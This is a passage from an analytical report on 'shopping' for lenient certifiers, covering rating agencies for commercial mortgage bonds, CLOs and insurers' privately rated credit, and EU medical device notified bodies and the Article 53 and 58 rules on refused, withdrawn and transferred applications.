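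| Unfavourable opinions stay hidden | Rule 17g-5 allows unsolicited ratings; EU agencies list preliminary contacts | Largely in the US, partly in the EU |
| Users cannot or do not discount | US federal rules no longer rely on ratings, and insurers' mortgage bonds have separate loss estimates | Partly; state rules still reward high ratings on insurers' other bonds |
| A lenient certifier loses little | Agencies face more lawsuits, inspections and penalties | Less so for corporate bonds; unclear for structured finance |

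## Ratings of commercial mortgage bonds, CLOs and private credit since 2010

Banks that sell commercial mortgage bonds still choose their rating agencies much as they did before 2008. The bonds are backed by loans on offices, shopping centres, hotels and apartment blocks. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, report that a bank consults several agencies privately and hires the ones it prefers, usually two. After the crisis, banks had seven or eight agencies to choose from.

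### How S&P lost a market and won part of it back

In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments. The new method tended to reduce the cushions against losses that S&P required. S&P used it to rate "fusion" deals, which mix a few large loans with many small ones and make up about a third of the market. But its reports to investors contained figures from the old, stricter method.

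In July 2011 investors asked how S&P had rated a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal. S&P found that its staff were using two conflicting calculations, announced a review, and withdrew its preliminary ratings the next day. This delayed the deal's closing by weeks. S&P then got no work on fusion deals for more than a year.

S&P had therefore used the more lenient method for about half a year and kept getting hired. It lost the business only after it withdrew a rating and left a client's deal unable to proceed. Investors were also angry, and doubts about S&P's competence probably explain part of the boycott. But a certifier could reasonably conclude from this episode that publicly correcting a mistake is riskier than making one.

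In September 2012 S&P published new criteria, which gave its analysts more discretion over the size of the cushion. Some investors called the criteria lenient. S&P also published a study meant to show that its new cushions could survive another Great Depression. According to the SEC (2015), the study relied on flawed assumptions and on data from decades after the Depression, and its original author complained that colleagues had turned it into a "sales pitch". JP Morgan soon hired S&P and three other agencies to rate a fusion deal. Some investors thought the bank wanted the extra ratings to calm worries about S&P's rating.

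S&P settled with the SEC in January 2015. It paid more than $58 million, plus $19 million to the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts, and agreed not to rate fusion deals for a year. It made some admissions about the 2011 reports, but neither admitted nor denied the findings about the 2012 criteria. An SEC official said the commission would not tolerate "race to the bottom" behaviour, but the violations concerned misleading statements, poor internal controls and missing records rather than leniency.

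Baghai and Becker tested whether S&P's ratings became more generous after its exclusion by comparing them with Moody's and Fitch's ratings of the same tranches. Their sample contains 3,678 ratings on 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014, and S&P rated 32 of those deals. Before July 2011, S&P did not disagree with the other two on any tranche. Afterwards its ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, equivalent to rating one tranche in ten a single step higher, such as A instead of A-. Without the tranches that every agency rated AAA, the difference was a fifth to a quarter of a notch.

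S&P was more generous only on larger deals and on deals from issuers with larger market shares, which suggests that it was catering to its most valuable clients. After September 2012 it regained about 28 percentage points of market share relative to Moody's and Fitch, but not all that it had lost. Baghai and Becker note that it may also have offered lower fees or better terms.

The effect is small, and the comparison with earlier years rests on few deals, because none of the three agencies rated a fusion deal between mid-2008 and mid-2010. But the method probably misses some leniency, because it can compare agencies only on tranches for which the issuer hired S&P and at least one of the other two. If a bank drops Moody's for being too strict, there is no Moody's rating to compare with S&P's. Baghai and Becker found no change in S&P's relative ratings outside fusion deals, yet Financial Advisor's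 *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P* reported that S&P rated 75% of single-borrower deals in 2014, and that bankers said its approach allowed smaller cushions than Moody's did.

### New agencies and the response of the old ones

ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) reported that banks also avoided Moody's after it demanded more protection for the riskiest commercial mortgage bonds. Around 2013 and 2014, smaller agencies including DBRS and Kroll (now KBRA) took business from the big three, and investors warned that the newcomers' ratings were too generous.

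In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Flynn and Ghent (2018) confirmed that the new agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones between 2009 and 2014. The gap was widest for interest-only tranches, which receive the interest left over after the other bonds have been paid theirs. Flynn and Ghent also found suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous as newcomers gained market share in a type of product, and that the established agencies' ratings were higher where there was more shopping.

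This looks like the race to the bottom that the catering models predict, but selective disclosure could produce a similar pattern, because issuers with more agencies to choose from would hire an established one mostly for the deals it happens to rate most favorably. The S&P case is clearer because its change in criteria is on record.

There is also evidence that ratings in this market improved overall. Chu and Rysman (2019) modelled agencies' incentives to favour issuers of commercial mortgage bonds, and found that the resulting distortion was important before the crisis and smaller afterwards. Ratings could still have become more generous as agencies competed for work during the recovery, while remaining less distorted than in 2006. Investors were worried about an arms race between agencies when S&P returned to the market at the start of 2016, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies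 approach a crossroad in CMBS*.

### CLO ratings during the pandemic

A collateralised loan obligation (CLO) works like a CDO but holds loans to companies, typically rated around B, well below investment grade. A manager keeps buying and selling loans after investors have bought the tranches. Griffin and Nickerson (2020), in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, studied 1,185 CLOs issued from 2014 to 2019, worth $591 billion in total. The average CLO held 285 loans, and its AAA tranches made up 61% of the deal.

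Between March and August 2020, as the pandemic hit company earnings, S&P and Moody's downgraded about a quarter by value of the loans backing CLOs, but only about 2% of the CLO tranches. Issuers usually make the AAA tranche as large as the agency allows, so a fall in loan quality should quickly affect the tranche ratings.

Griffin and Nickerson tested several innocent explanations and rejected them. Loan prices had fallen in line with the downgrades, so the agencies had not been too harsh on the loans. The CLOs had not built up spare protection before the pandemic, and most pools had become riskier since the sale. The agencies' models also did not imply that only the junior tranches would be damaged.

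They did find that the agencies had not followed their own models. About 8% of AAA tranches no longer met S&P's main modelling test, but S&P had not downgraded any AAA tranche or warned that it might. Moody's announcements implied that 29% of top-rated tranches would lose a notch if the credit risk of their pools rose by 15%. None of the top-rated tranches whose pools had deteriorated that much had been downgraded.

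CLO managers had also made their pools look safer by selling risky loans and buying shorter ones, which the agencies' models treat as less likely to default. Griffin and Nickerson doubt that two three-year loans in succession are safer than one six-year loan. They calculate that 12.5% of AAA tranches would have failed S&P's test without the shift to shorter loans. S&P's changes to its criteria in 2019 had also reduced failures, since 13.4% would have failed under the earlier version. In the published paper, Griffin and Nickerson (2023) also rule out changes in the correlation between loans as an explanation for the lack of downgrades among senior tranches.

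None of this shows that issuers shopped for lenient agencies. Griffin and Nickerson say they can't explain why the agencies departed from their models. The agencies may have feared losing business. A statement of facts in S&P's settlement with the US Department of Justice over the financial crisis records executives' complaints that the company had avoided downgrades for that reason. But the agencies may instead have expected the pandemic's effects to pass. The paper discloses that Griffin owns firms that consult on ratings and investigate fraud.

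The best defence of the agencies is that senior CLO tranches have rarely lost money, in 2020 or before. About 39% of the average CLO in the sample ranked below the AAA tranches. If lenders recover half of what they are owed on defaulted loans, almost four fifths of the loans would have to default before an AAA tranche lost anything. A tranche can therefore fail S&P's test and still be very safe.

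An AAA rating, however, is supposed to mean that a bond would survive conditions much worse than those of 2020, so we can't judge from a good record in milder conditions whether a tranche deserved AAA or only AA. An investor who plans to hold the bond until it is repaid may not care about the difference, but it matters more to a buyer whose capital requirement depends on the rating.

### Private letter ratings and insurers' capital

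Private credit is lending by investment funds, insurers and similar investors outside the banks and public bond markets. Much of insurers' private credit has a private letter rating, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. US insurance regulators nevertheless give these ratings the same weight as public ones when they set capital requirements.

A life insurer must set aside about $1.5 million for a $100 million bond rated BBB, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB+, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Small differences in rating became more valuable in 2021, when the NAIC replaced its six categories with twenty. Until then, every bond from AAA to A- had the same capital charge of 0.39%. The charge is now 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A-.

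Skreta and Veldkamp's model implies that ratings inflation would disappear if investors paid for ratings. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study *Market Knows Best*, say investors pay for private letter ratings but still find these ratings inflated. The model assumes that investors want information, but an insurer may want only the lower capital requirement.

Life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt grew from $46 billion (1.5% of their bond portfolios) in 2018 to $481 billion (about 12%) in 2025. SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that private letter ratings made up 25% of the securities filings the NAIC reviewed in 2023 and 42% in 2024. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use.

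*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that insurers facing larger increases in capital charges under the 2021 reform bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were already short of capital. They bought more publicly placed bonds with private ratings too, but not more privately placed bonds with public ratings, which suggests that they wanted the private rating itself. Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but if that were the main reason, the reform should have made little difference to which insurers used them.

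### Whether private ratings are too high

The NAIC made the most direct comparison, using 109 securities that its staff had rated and that later received a private rating. The private ratings were about three notches higher on average. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the average gap as 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. The private rating raised 17 securities from below investment grade to investment grade. These securities can't represent the whole market, because insurers unhappy with the staff's rating have the most reason to seek another. But insurers that do so are shopping, and the figures show how much they could gain. The NAIC withdrew its report in May 2025 after agencies objected. It said the report needed more editorial work, and it had not published a new version by June 2026.

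Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter. Those with private ratings had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than those with public ratings, a difference of $1.9 million on a $100 million bond. The comparison accounts for differences such as whether a bond is secured on the borrower's assets, which is more common among privately rated bonds and can justify a better rating. Capital charges also fell when bonds switched from public to private ratings.

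In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School used insurers' regulatory filings to measure how often an insurer wrote down a bond because it no longer expected to recover the full value. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be written down as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, although the rate was still below 1%. The difference was equivalent to two or three notches. Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. Correcting the ratings would require life insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital.

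Morningstar DBRS said the paper contained "egregious errors and assumptions". KBRA published a detailed reply by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They object that a write-down is an accounting decision and not a default, that the study counts a write-down of one dollar the same as one of several million, and that its data don't identify the agency behind each rating. They also point out that the strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, about a tenth of the privately rated total, while the capital estimate applies a two-notch correction to all of them. Even with that correction, they add, the extra capital is only about 0.5% of what the industry has. KBRA sells private ratings and so has an interest in the answer, but these criticisms are reasonable. However, some insurers hold far more of this debt than others, so the industry-wide 0.5% understates the effect on them.

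Drexler and Polacek avoid the first objection by counting as defaults the bonds that insurers reported in the lowest regulatory category, which is for debt rated CC or worse. They found that privately rated bonds defaulted more often than comparable publicly rated ones by 0.5 percentage points, or about one notch. The difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches, among the safer-rated half of the bonds, and they found no difference among the riskier half. KBRA describes the reverse pattern in the Columbia results, so any claim about which private ratings are most inflated is doubtful. Both studies depend on small numbers of failures. Drexler and Polacek had 64 defaults among privately rated bonds and 172 among publicly rated ones, all from years without a long recession.

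Privately rated bonds also paid about 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Drexler and Polacek attribute a substantial part of this gap to private bonds being harder to sell, so the full gap overstates how inflated the ratings are. When they compared bonds with similar yields, a private rating no longer predicted more defaults. Insurers had apparently recognised the extra risk and demanded higher yields for it, but the capital rules did not account for it.

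### Egan-Jones and the regulators' response

Egan-Jones is the agency that has attracted the most criticism. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that it issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, or roughly one per analyst every two working days. Its founder, Sean Egan, compares the company to Tesla and says that investment in technology, including AI, lets a small staff produce good reports quickly. He also argues that Egan-Jones brings competition to a market dominated by the big three, and questions his rivals' record. The car lender Tricolor, for example, had ratings equivalent to investment grade before it went bankrupt.

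Issuing many ratings doesn't prove that an agency's ratings are too generous. But Gschossmann and colleagues cite research from 2024 which found that Egan-Jones's ratings were more optimistically biased, and the investment firms Blue Owl, Carlyle and Apollo have stated in fund documents that they do not accept them. An agency can evidently do well even if some of the largest investors in its market don't trust it, as long as regulators accept its ratings.

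Regulators first asked for more information. Since the filings for 2019, insurers have had to prove that a privately rated bond has a rating, and since 2022 they have also had to submit the agency's written reasons for it. From 2024, a bond without these reasons counts as if it were rated CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. The Bank for International Settlements has also warned that inflated ratings could add to the risk of forced sales in a crisis (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*).

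Since January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. They may look at how other agencies rate similar securities and whether the bond's yield is too high for its grade. Drexler and Polacek found that yields predicted defaults better than private ratings did, which suggests that a high yield is a useful warning. A yield test will also flag some sound bonds that are merely hard to sell. In June 2026 the NAIC was taking comments on a further proposal to test the agencies themselves, which would allow it to stop accepting ratings from those with persistent problems.

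It is too early to measure the effect of the power to challenge ratings, and the evidence on the earlier rules is mixed. Drexler and Polacek found that by 2025 the insurers hit hardest by the capital reform were no longer using private ratings more than other insurers, and think the disclosure rules may be one reason. Gschossmann and colleagues, using a different measure of exposure, found that the reform's effect was still growing at the end of 2024. Across the industry, the number of private ratings reported to the insurance regulators rose more than sixfold between 2022 and 2025.

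## How manufacturers chose among medical device notified bodies

Unlike bond buyers, who can give less weight to a rating they doubt, patients cannot adjust for a doubtful certificate. Under the old EU rules, they therefore depended on how well governments supervised the notified bodies.

Three EU directives from the 1990s governed medical devices until two regulations adopted in 2017 began to replace them. Manufacturers certified low-risk products such as sticking plasters themselves, but riskier ones, from tracheal tubes to artificial hips, needed a certificate from a notified body. In August 2011 there were 78 notified bodies, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012). Twenty-four European countries, Turkey and Australia had designated them, and a certificate from any one body allowed a manufacturer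 to sell in 32 countries.

Each country designated and supervised its own notified bodies. The Commission called the directives' minimum requirements "very vague". National authorities had written a joint handbook on designation, but none of them had to follow it. If a country supervised a notified body loosely, the country kept that body's business, while most of the patients exposed to the body's mistakes lived elsewhere. Authorities, manufacturers and notified bodies all reported that assessments differed significantly in depth, particularly in how carefully notified bodies checked a manufacturer's clinical evidence.

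Rival manufacturers sometimes noticed poor assessments. The makers of a new type of catheter complained to the Commission that one notified body had assessed a competitor's devices badly. After a long investigation, the country responsible withdrew that body's designation for this type of device because the body lacked the necessary expertise. Few outsiders could have made such a complaint. *A qualitative study exploring policy-amenable factors influencing medical device-related patient safety* (Harkin, 2024) notes that confidentiality clauses covered the assessment data. A four-digit number next to the CE mark identified the notified body, but the EU's database of certificates was closed to the public. A surgeon could not see what evidence the notified body had accepted.

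### The invented hip implant

In 2012 the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *The Daily Telegraph* tested whether a dangerous device could get through this system. Experts wrote a dossier for a fictitious hip implant, modelled on a real one recalled on safety grounds in 2010. In both designs, the two halves of the joint were metal and rubbed against each other. Reporters then posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer seeking a certificate.

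The undercover investigators approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies, according to *Undercover action* by the BMJ's editor, Godlee (2012). The one to which they eventually submitted the dossier was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions provisional approval in both Slovakia and the Czech Republic, so a second notified body may have given an informal indication. It adds that a notified body's representative said they were on the side of the manufacturer and not the patients, and that the fee varied with whether the device passed. Such a fee can tempt a notified body to pass a device, just as a rating agency can be tempted to inflate a rating if the issuer pays only for one it likes.

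Some notified bodies told the reporters that representatives in Asia handled applications from outside the EU. In Seoul, the reporters met the Korean partner of ITC, a Czech notified body. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes the meeting as a sales pitch in which the hosts would effectively guarantee the implant access to the European market. The Daily Telegraph's *Faulty medical implants investigation* (2012) reports that the hosts quoted $17,000 for certification, four times what ITC's Czech office had suggested, and another $12,000 for advice on getting the certificate.

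Notified bodies may not sell advice to the companies they assess. The Korean firm's president said that separate, independent companies did the advising and the assessing, but an employee later told the reporters that the same people worked for both. A manager said that no application had ever failed. The employee also said that the European system was easier than the American one because manufacturers paid the notified bodies, which therefore wanted applications to succeed.

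A Hong Kong firm that worked with 3eC, a Slovak notified body, also claimed a 100% success rate. Its representative said he reviewed each file before the notified body saw it and told the client what was missing. This resembles a preliminary rating, since the client learns of problems before anyone has to refuse the application. A perfect success rate is weak evidence of leniency, because a good adviser could achieve it by getting clients to fix their files. Such a rate is more troubling if the same person advises the client and assesses the file.

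Other notified bodies offered different favours. According to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*, an executive at SGS in Budapest told the reporters how to sell the Chinese-made implant as a European one. EVPU, another notified body, explained how a British company could represent the manufacturer. Two notified bodies in Turkey said they would loosen requirements to speed up approval.

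### Replies, and a fruit net

SGS replied that its technical review would have caught the implant's problems and that the implant would not have received a CE mark. It said discussing own-brand labelling was a proper part of understanding a client's needs. ITC said it had complied with the law, and its Korean partner called the meeting "simply a private talk" that included some exaggeration. EVPU declined to comment.

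Hungary's medical authority investigated the country's notified bodies and cleared them. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* says that the bodies knew of the risks, and that they had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer because they had too little data about the device. This is a fair defence against the charge of approving the implant, but it doesn't answer the complaint about labelling advice. The authority was also judging bodies in its own country.

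Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, responded in *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants* (2012) that its members were committed to safety and would accept strong, harmonised supervision. In October 2012, the members had agreed to make a code of conduct mandatory. But membership was voluntary, so a notified body that disliked the code could leave. Yeo reports in *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) that membership fell somewhat after this and that two members had recently decided not to meet the code's standards.

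British officials were less defensive than the notified bodies. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012) quotes the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, calling the weakness "completely unacceptable". The UK device regulator agreed that supervision of notified bodies had to improve.

In a later test, the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten presented a fruit net to notified bodies as a vaginal mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, and again got encouraging replies. Better evidence on real meshes comes from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, which examined the technical files of nine pelvic meshes used in the Netherlands and concluded that none properly substantiated the product's safety and performance. Notified bodies had evidently accepted weak files, though RIVM's finding doesn't show that the manufacturers had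 looked for a lenient assessor.

The two undercover tests show that some notified bodies were lenient, or at least willing to sound lenient, and that they or their agents competed for clients on that basis. Neither test ended in a certificate, and an assessor may not do what a salesman promised. The 14 notified bodies were probably not typical of the 78, since the reporters concentrated on eastern Europe and looked for weak points.

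But a manufacturer needs only one certificate. Suppose that only 5 of the 78 notified bodies would have passed a dangerous implant. A manufacturer that contacted 14 at random would have had a 64% chance of reaching at least one of the five, and one with a well-informed consultant could have applied to one of them directly. In the earlier example, assessors made independent mistakes, so a manufacturer had to keep applying until one of them wrongly approved its device. A consistently lenient notified body is easier to exploit because manufacturers can find it by reputation.

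Nobody has measured how often manufacturers did this. Griffin and colleagues could compare what S&P's and Moody's models implied for the same CDO and then follow its downgrades. But a device usually had a certificate from only one notified body, and outsiders could see neither its file nor any earlier application. The reporters' test with an invented hip implant comes closest to comparing how different notified bodies treated the same product, but they submitted the full dossier to only one of them.

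The number of injuries that resulted is also unknown. The Commission had no consolidated incident figures for the member states, which used different reporting criteria. In 2010 Germany sent roughly 40% of the warnings that national authorities exchanged, while some countries sent few or none. A notified body could have looked safer than a stricter rival if its clients sold mainly in countries that rarely reported incidents.

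### Joint inspections from 2013

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone, and up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The case involved fraud rather than certifier shopping, but notified bodies announced inspections in advance, which helped the fraud go undetected.

In February 2012, months before the undercover reports appeared, the Commission and member states agreed to tighten their controls. National authorities first reviewed the notified bodies they had designated for high-risk devices. In at least eight countries, these reviews led to corrective measures or limits on what a notified body could assess, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014).

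In early 2013, inspectors from the European Commission and several countries began examining notified bodies together. By November 2014 they had carried out 25 voluntary joint inspections in 23 countries, according to the Commission's *PIP Action Plan*. By May 2014, when inspectors had covered 22 of the countries, every inspection had found between 5 and 20 faults. In about half of the countries, the notified body had between one and six major faults. The most common problems were poor evidence that staff were qualified, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and inadequate sampling of the files for medium-risk devices.

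Only 5 of the first 22 notified bodies inspected had ever made an unannounced visit to a manufacturer. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so but never used it. This could be a sign of catering to manufacturers, since a notified body that started surprise visits on its own might have lost clients to rivals that gave notice. But national authorities hadn't insisted on such visits either, and about half were only then starting to ask for them. Unannounced visits gradually became more common after the Commission formally recommended them in September 2013. By April 2014, all 42 notified bodies at a meeting in Brussels had procedures for such visits or were finishing those procedures, and most had made unannounced visits or were starting trials.

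These inspections are better evidence about ordinary notified bodies than the undercover tests are. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, explains that the inspectors tried to choose one in each country, with a mix of sizes and ages, and did not pick out suspects. They found that weak procedures were widespread, but did not check whether unsafe devices had passed or whether clients had come for an easy assessment. FDAnews' *EU is ‘Raising the Bar’ on Notified Bodies, Joint Audits Report Shows* says that an interim report rated compliance "generally satisfactory", despite multiple problems.

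The number of notified bodies that lost their status as a result is hard to establish. Maxwell found five penalties in the EU's public database by October 2013, after 12 joint inspections. Three notified bodies, in Britain, Lithuania and Turkey, had lost their designation under the main device directive, and a second Turkish one was suspended. The fifth, EVPU from the undercover investigation, lost its designation for active implants such as pacemakers. That penalty did not cover hip implants, which came under the main directive.

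Gert Bos, then president of Team-NB, counted at least two removals, two suspensions and two voluntary withdrawals. The Commission's 2014 paper reports only one complete loss of designation following a joint inspection. The database probably listed some voluntary departures as withdrawals, and EVPU's withdrawal was only partial. The Commission adds that several other notified bodies stopped work during 2013 without an inspection, or before one was announced.

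Other penalties never became public. Some authorities barred notified bodies from taking new clients or adding products to existing certificates, and Bos said that the database had no place to record this. A hospital therefore couldn't tell that the notified body that had certified its implants had been restricted.

A regulation adopted in September 2013 made joint inspections compulsory, and a country could no longer designate a notified body without one. One of the first five inspections led to the rejection of a new applicant. The inspections made leniency riskier for notified bodies and also for the manufacturers that chose lenient ones. When a notified body lost its designation, its certificates became invalid, and its clients had to transfer to another body before they could market new batches.

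Notified bodies also withdrew more than 1,000 certificates from clients in 2014, for reasons that included serious faults and manufacturers refusing audits, according to SRA's *EU medtech notified bodies continue with tough act* (2015). Without comparable figures for earlier years, we can't tell how much stricter they had become.

### The number of notified bodies

The number of notified bodies fell for most of the decade and then recovered under the new regulations. The available counts cover different laws and sometimes different countries, so small changes between them mean little. *Notified Bodies (NBs)* (2018), from the manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe, starts with 87 bodies in 2012, more than the Commission had counted a year earlier. The later figures come from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) and from Gesundheit Österreich (2025), an Austrian public health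 institute that surveys notified bodies for the Commission.

| Date | Number | Law under which they worked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 78 | The three old directives | European Commission |
| October 2013 | 75 | The main device directive | Maxwell |
| July 2015 | 63 | The main device directive | Yeo |
| July 2018 | 59 | The old directives | MedTech Europe |
| 2020 | 18 | The new regulations | Team-NB |
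| 2022 | 36 | The new regulations | Team-NB |
| 2023 | 42 | The new regulations | Team-NB |
| December 2025 | 53 | The new regulations | Gesundheit Österreich |

MedTech Europe's *Implementing the new IVD and Medical Devices Regulations* (2017) says that more than a quarter of notified bodies had closed or narrowed their scope in three years. The association wanted governments to designate new bodies faster, so it had reason to stress the losses. Team-NB's director told Yeo that some notified bodies had left after an inspection, while others could not meet the new rules or had merged, so not all the losses were penalties for leniency.

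The figure for 2020 is low because the change of law required every notified body to apply again, which MedTech Europe expected to take 18 months on average. Many continued to work under the old directives in the meantime. By December 2020, 44 of the 49 notified bodies still designated under the old directives, excluding Turkey's, had applied under the new device regulation, along with only six newcomers, according to *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020). The new law therefore changed how notified bodies were supervised, and later how refused applications were treated, more than it changed who did the assessing.

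Manufacturers now have dozens of notified bodies to choose from, but a few issue a large share of the certificates. Of the 41 in Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new regulations by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. During the changeover to these regulations, manufacturers worried about finding any notified body with time for them, so they had little room to shop for a lenient one. That shortage has eased. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that notified bodies have cut staff because they have less work, so they may have to compete harder for clients.

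## Rules on refused, withdrawn and transferred medical device applications

Device manufacturers in the EU can still choose their notified body, but they must now disclose earlier refusals. Article 53 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which has applied since May 2021, lets a manufacturer apply to any notified body designated for its type of device, but only to one at a time for the same assessment. When it applies, the manufacturer must declare whether it withdrew an application from another notified body before a decision, and give information about any application for the same assessment that another body refused. When a manufacturer withdraws an application, the notified body must tell all the others.

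If bonds had similar rules, Mizuho could not have had S&P and Moody's working on the same deal at once, and the second agency would have known about the first.

The regulation also restricts how notified bodies find clients, which matters given the sales pitches that undercover reporters heard in 2012. A notified body may not suggest in its advertising that its assessments are "quicker, easier or less stringent" than its rivals'. It must also sign its contracts with the manufacturer, not with an intermediary.

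### One implant and two notified bodies

Suppose a company has little clinical evidence for its new knee implant. It asks notified bodies A and B for quotations. Before quoting, each must check that the product is a medical device and which risk class it belongs to, but the conversation can easily go further. A's staff say they would probably want another clinical trial, while B's staff sound satisfied. Article 53 doesn't require anyone to report these conversations, so the company can apply to B without anyone else learning what A's staff said.

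The largest gap in the rules is probably that, before applying, a manufacturer could still lawfully sound out as many notified bodies as the undercover reporters did. A company that chooses well at this stage never receives a refusal that it has to declare.

But suppose the company applies to A, which can start sooner. A checks that the application is complete, that its designation covers knee implants and that it has enough staff. It accepts the application, and a year later its reviewers conclude that the evidence is too weak. The company can run the trial, wait for A to refuse the certificate, or withdraw. What others learn depends on when the application ends and who ends it. Notified bodies must record refusals and withdrawals in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, but the public can see only some of these records.

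| What happened at A | What B can learn | What the regulation makes public |
|---|---|---|
| A gave a discouraging answer to an enquiry | Nothing, unless the company mentions it | Nothing |
| A turned down the application at the first check | The refusal, from EUDAMED and from the company | Nothing |
| The company withdrew before A decided | The withdrawal, from EUDAMED and from the company | Nothing |
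| A refused the certificate after assessing the implant | The refusal, from EUDAMED and from the company | The refusal |

A company that expects a refusal therefore does better to withdraw its application first. Surgeons and hospitals won't find out, and under Article 53 the company must declare whether it withdrew but not why.

The company now applies to B, which sees the withdrawal. B may demand any information it needs for its assessment, and a careful reviewer would ask for whatever A had written to the company about the evidence. But Article 53 doesn't oblige A to send B its reasons, and B may approve the implant without explaining why A was wrong.

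One good argument for leaving B this freedom is that A may have been mistaken. Most refusals also have little to do with safety. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) gives reasons for 1,149 refused applications. In 55%, the device was outside the range that the notified body could assess. Another 16% were incomplete, and in 13% the manufacturer had put the product in the wrong class or wrongly treated it as a medical device. A refusal recorded without a reason is therefore weak evidence against a device, and B has to find out the reason to learn much from it.

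In the earlier example, a manufacturer that could try two assessors got a dangerous product certified 19% of the time. If B knows about A's refusal and is careful enough as a result to cut its error rate from 10% to 5%, the figure falls to 14.5%.

For implants in the highest risk class, B must also consult an independent panel of experts about its assessment of the clinical evidence. The panel can't veto the certificate, but if B doesn't follow its advice, B must justify this to the national authorities, and the European Commission lists such cases. This helps even if B has ignored A's refusal. However, the panels had issued only 31 opinions by the time of the Commission's evaluation, although notified bodies made 77 submissions in 2024 alone. Both figures include diagnostic tests. A manufacturer can also avoid the panel if it is modifying a device it already sells and the notified body agrees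 that the change doesn't worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

The company could also redesign the implant. The ban on parallel applications and the duty to disclose refusals both apply to the "same" assessment, and the regulation doesn't define how much a device must change before its assessment is a different one. If the company alters the coating or narrows the group of patients, it can argue that A never refused this version. Skreta and Veldkamp expected bond issuers to escape a disclosure law in a similar way. Some redesigns fix the fault that led to the refusal, so a rule that treated every new version as the old device would also be wrong. The duty to disclose withdrawals may be harder to escape, because its wording is not limited to the same assessment.

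### The database arrived late

When EU lawmakers adopted the regulation in 2017, the Commission expected EUDAMED to be fully working and mandatory between 2022 and 2024. The part covering notified bodies and certificates opened for voluntary use in 2021, and the Commission later made its use mandatory from 28 May 2026. By late 2025 more than 85,000 people and organisations were using the three parts then open, but the Commission described the data as incomplete.

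For the first five years, B therefore had to rely more on the company's own declaration, which is least reliable when the company has something to hide. Even if every notified body now made its entries, the database would take years to build up a useful history of refusals. It is too early to tell whether second notified bodies take much notice of earlier refusals.

### Moving an existing certificate

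A manufacturer may also want to leave a notified body that has already certified its device, perhaps because it is unhappy with the fees or service or fears that the next audit will go badly. Article 58 of the European Union's regulation allows the move and requires a written agreement between the manufacturer, the new notified body and, "where practicable", the old one. The agreement must specify when the old certificates end, which documents will be transferred, and the last serial or lot number for which the old body is responsible. The old body then withdraws its certificates.

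The manufacturer doesn't have to give a reason for leaving. Article 58 doesn't require the old body to warn the new one about unresolved faults, and it doesn't specify how much of the assessment the new body must repeat. The transferred documents may reveal the faults, but the parties decide which documents to include. Outsiders may find the record hard to interpret, because a notified body "withdraws" a certificate both when a manufacturer moves to another body and when it no longer meets the requirements.

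### Why a shortage limited shopping

The early shortage of notified bodies came partly from slow designation. Organisations waited 1,041 days on average to be designated as notified bodies, although the most recent took 745. Meanwhile, thousands of devices approved under the old law needed new certificates. When the Commission asked for evidence, 112 of 275 contributions named limited capacity and long delays as main obstacles.

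A manufacturer that needs certificates for both its quality system and its product usually waits 13 to 24 months, and is itself responsible for about half of that time. Completing assessments with three notified bodies in turn takes three to six years, whereas parallel applications would take two years at most. The manufacturer also pays fees each time. These average about €119,000 for a first quality system certificate and a first product certificate together, and the lost sales could easily cost more. Withdrawing early saves some time, but the manufacturer still has to join another queue.

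The shortage also meant that notified bodies lost less money by being strict. If another client is waiting, a notified body that refuses an application soon earns the same fee from someone else, so it gains almost nothing by approving a bad product.

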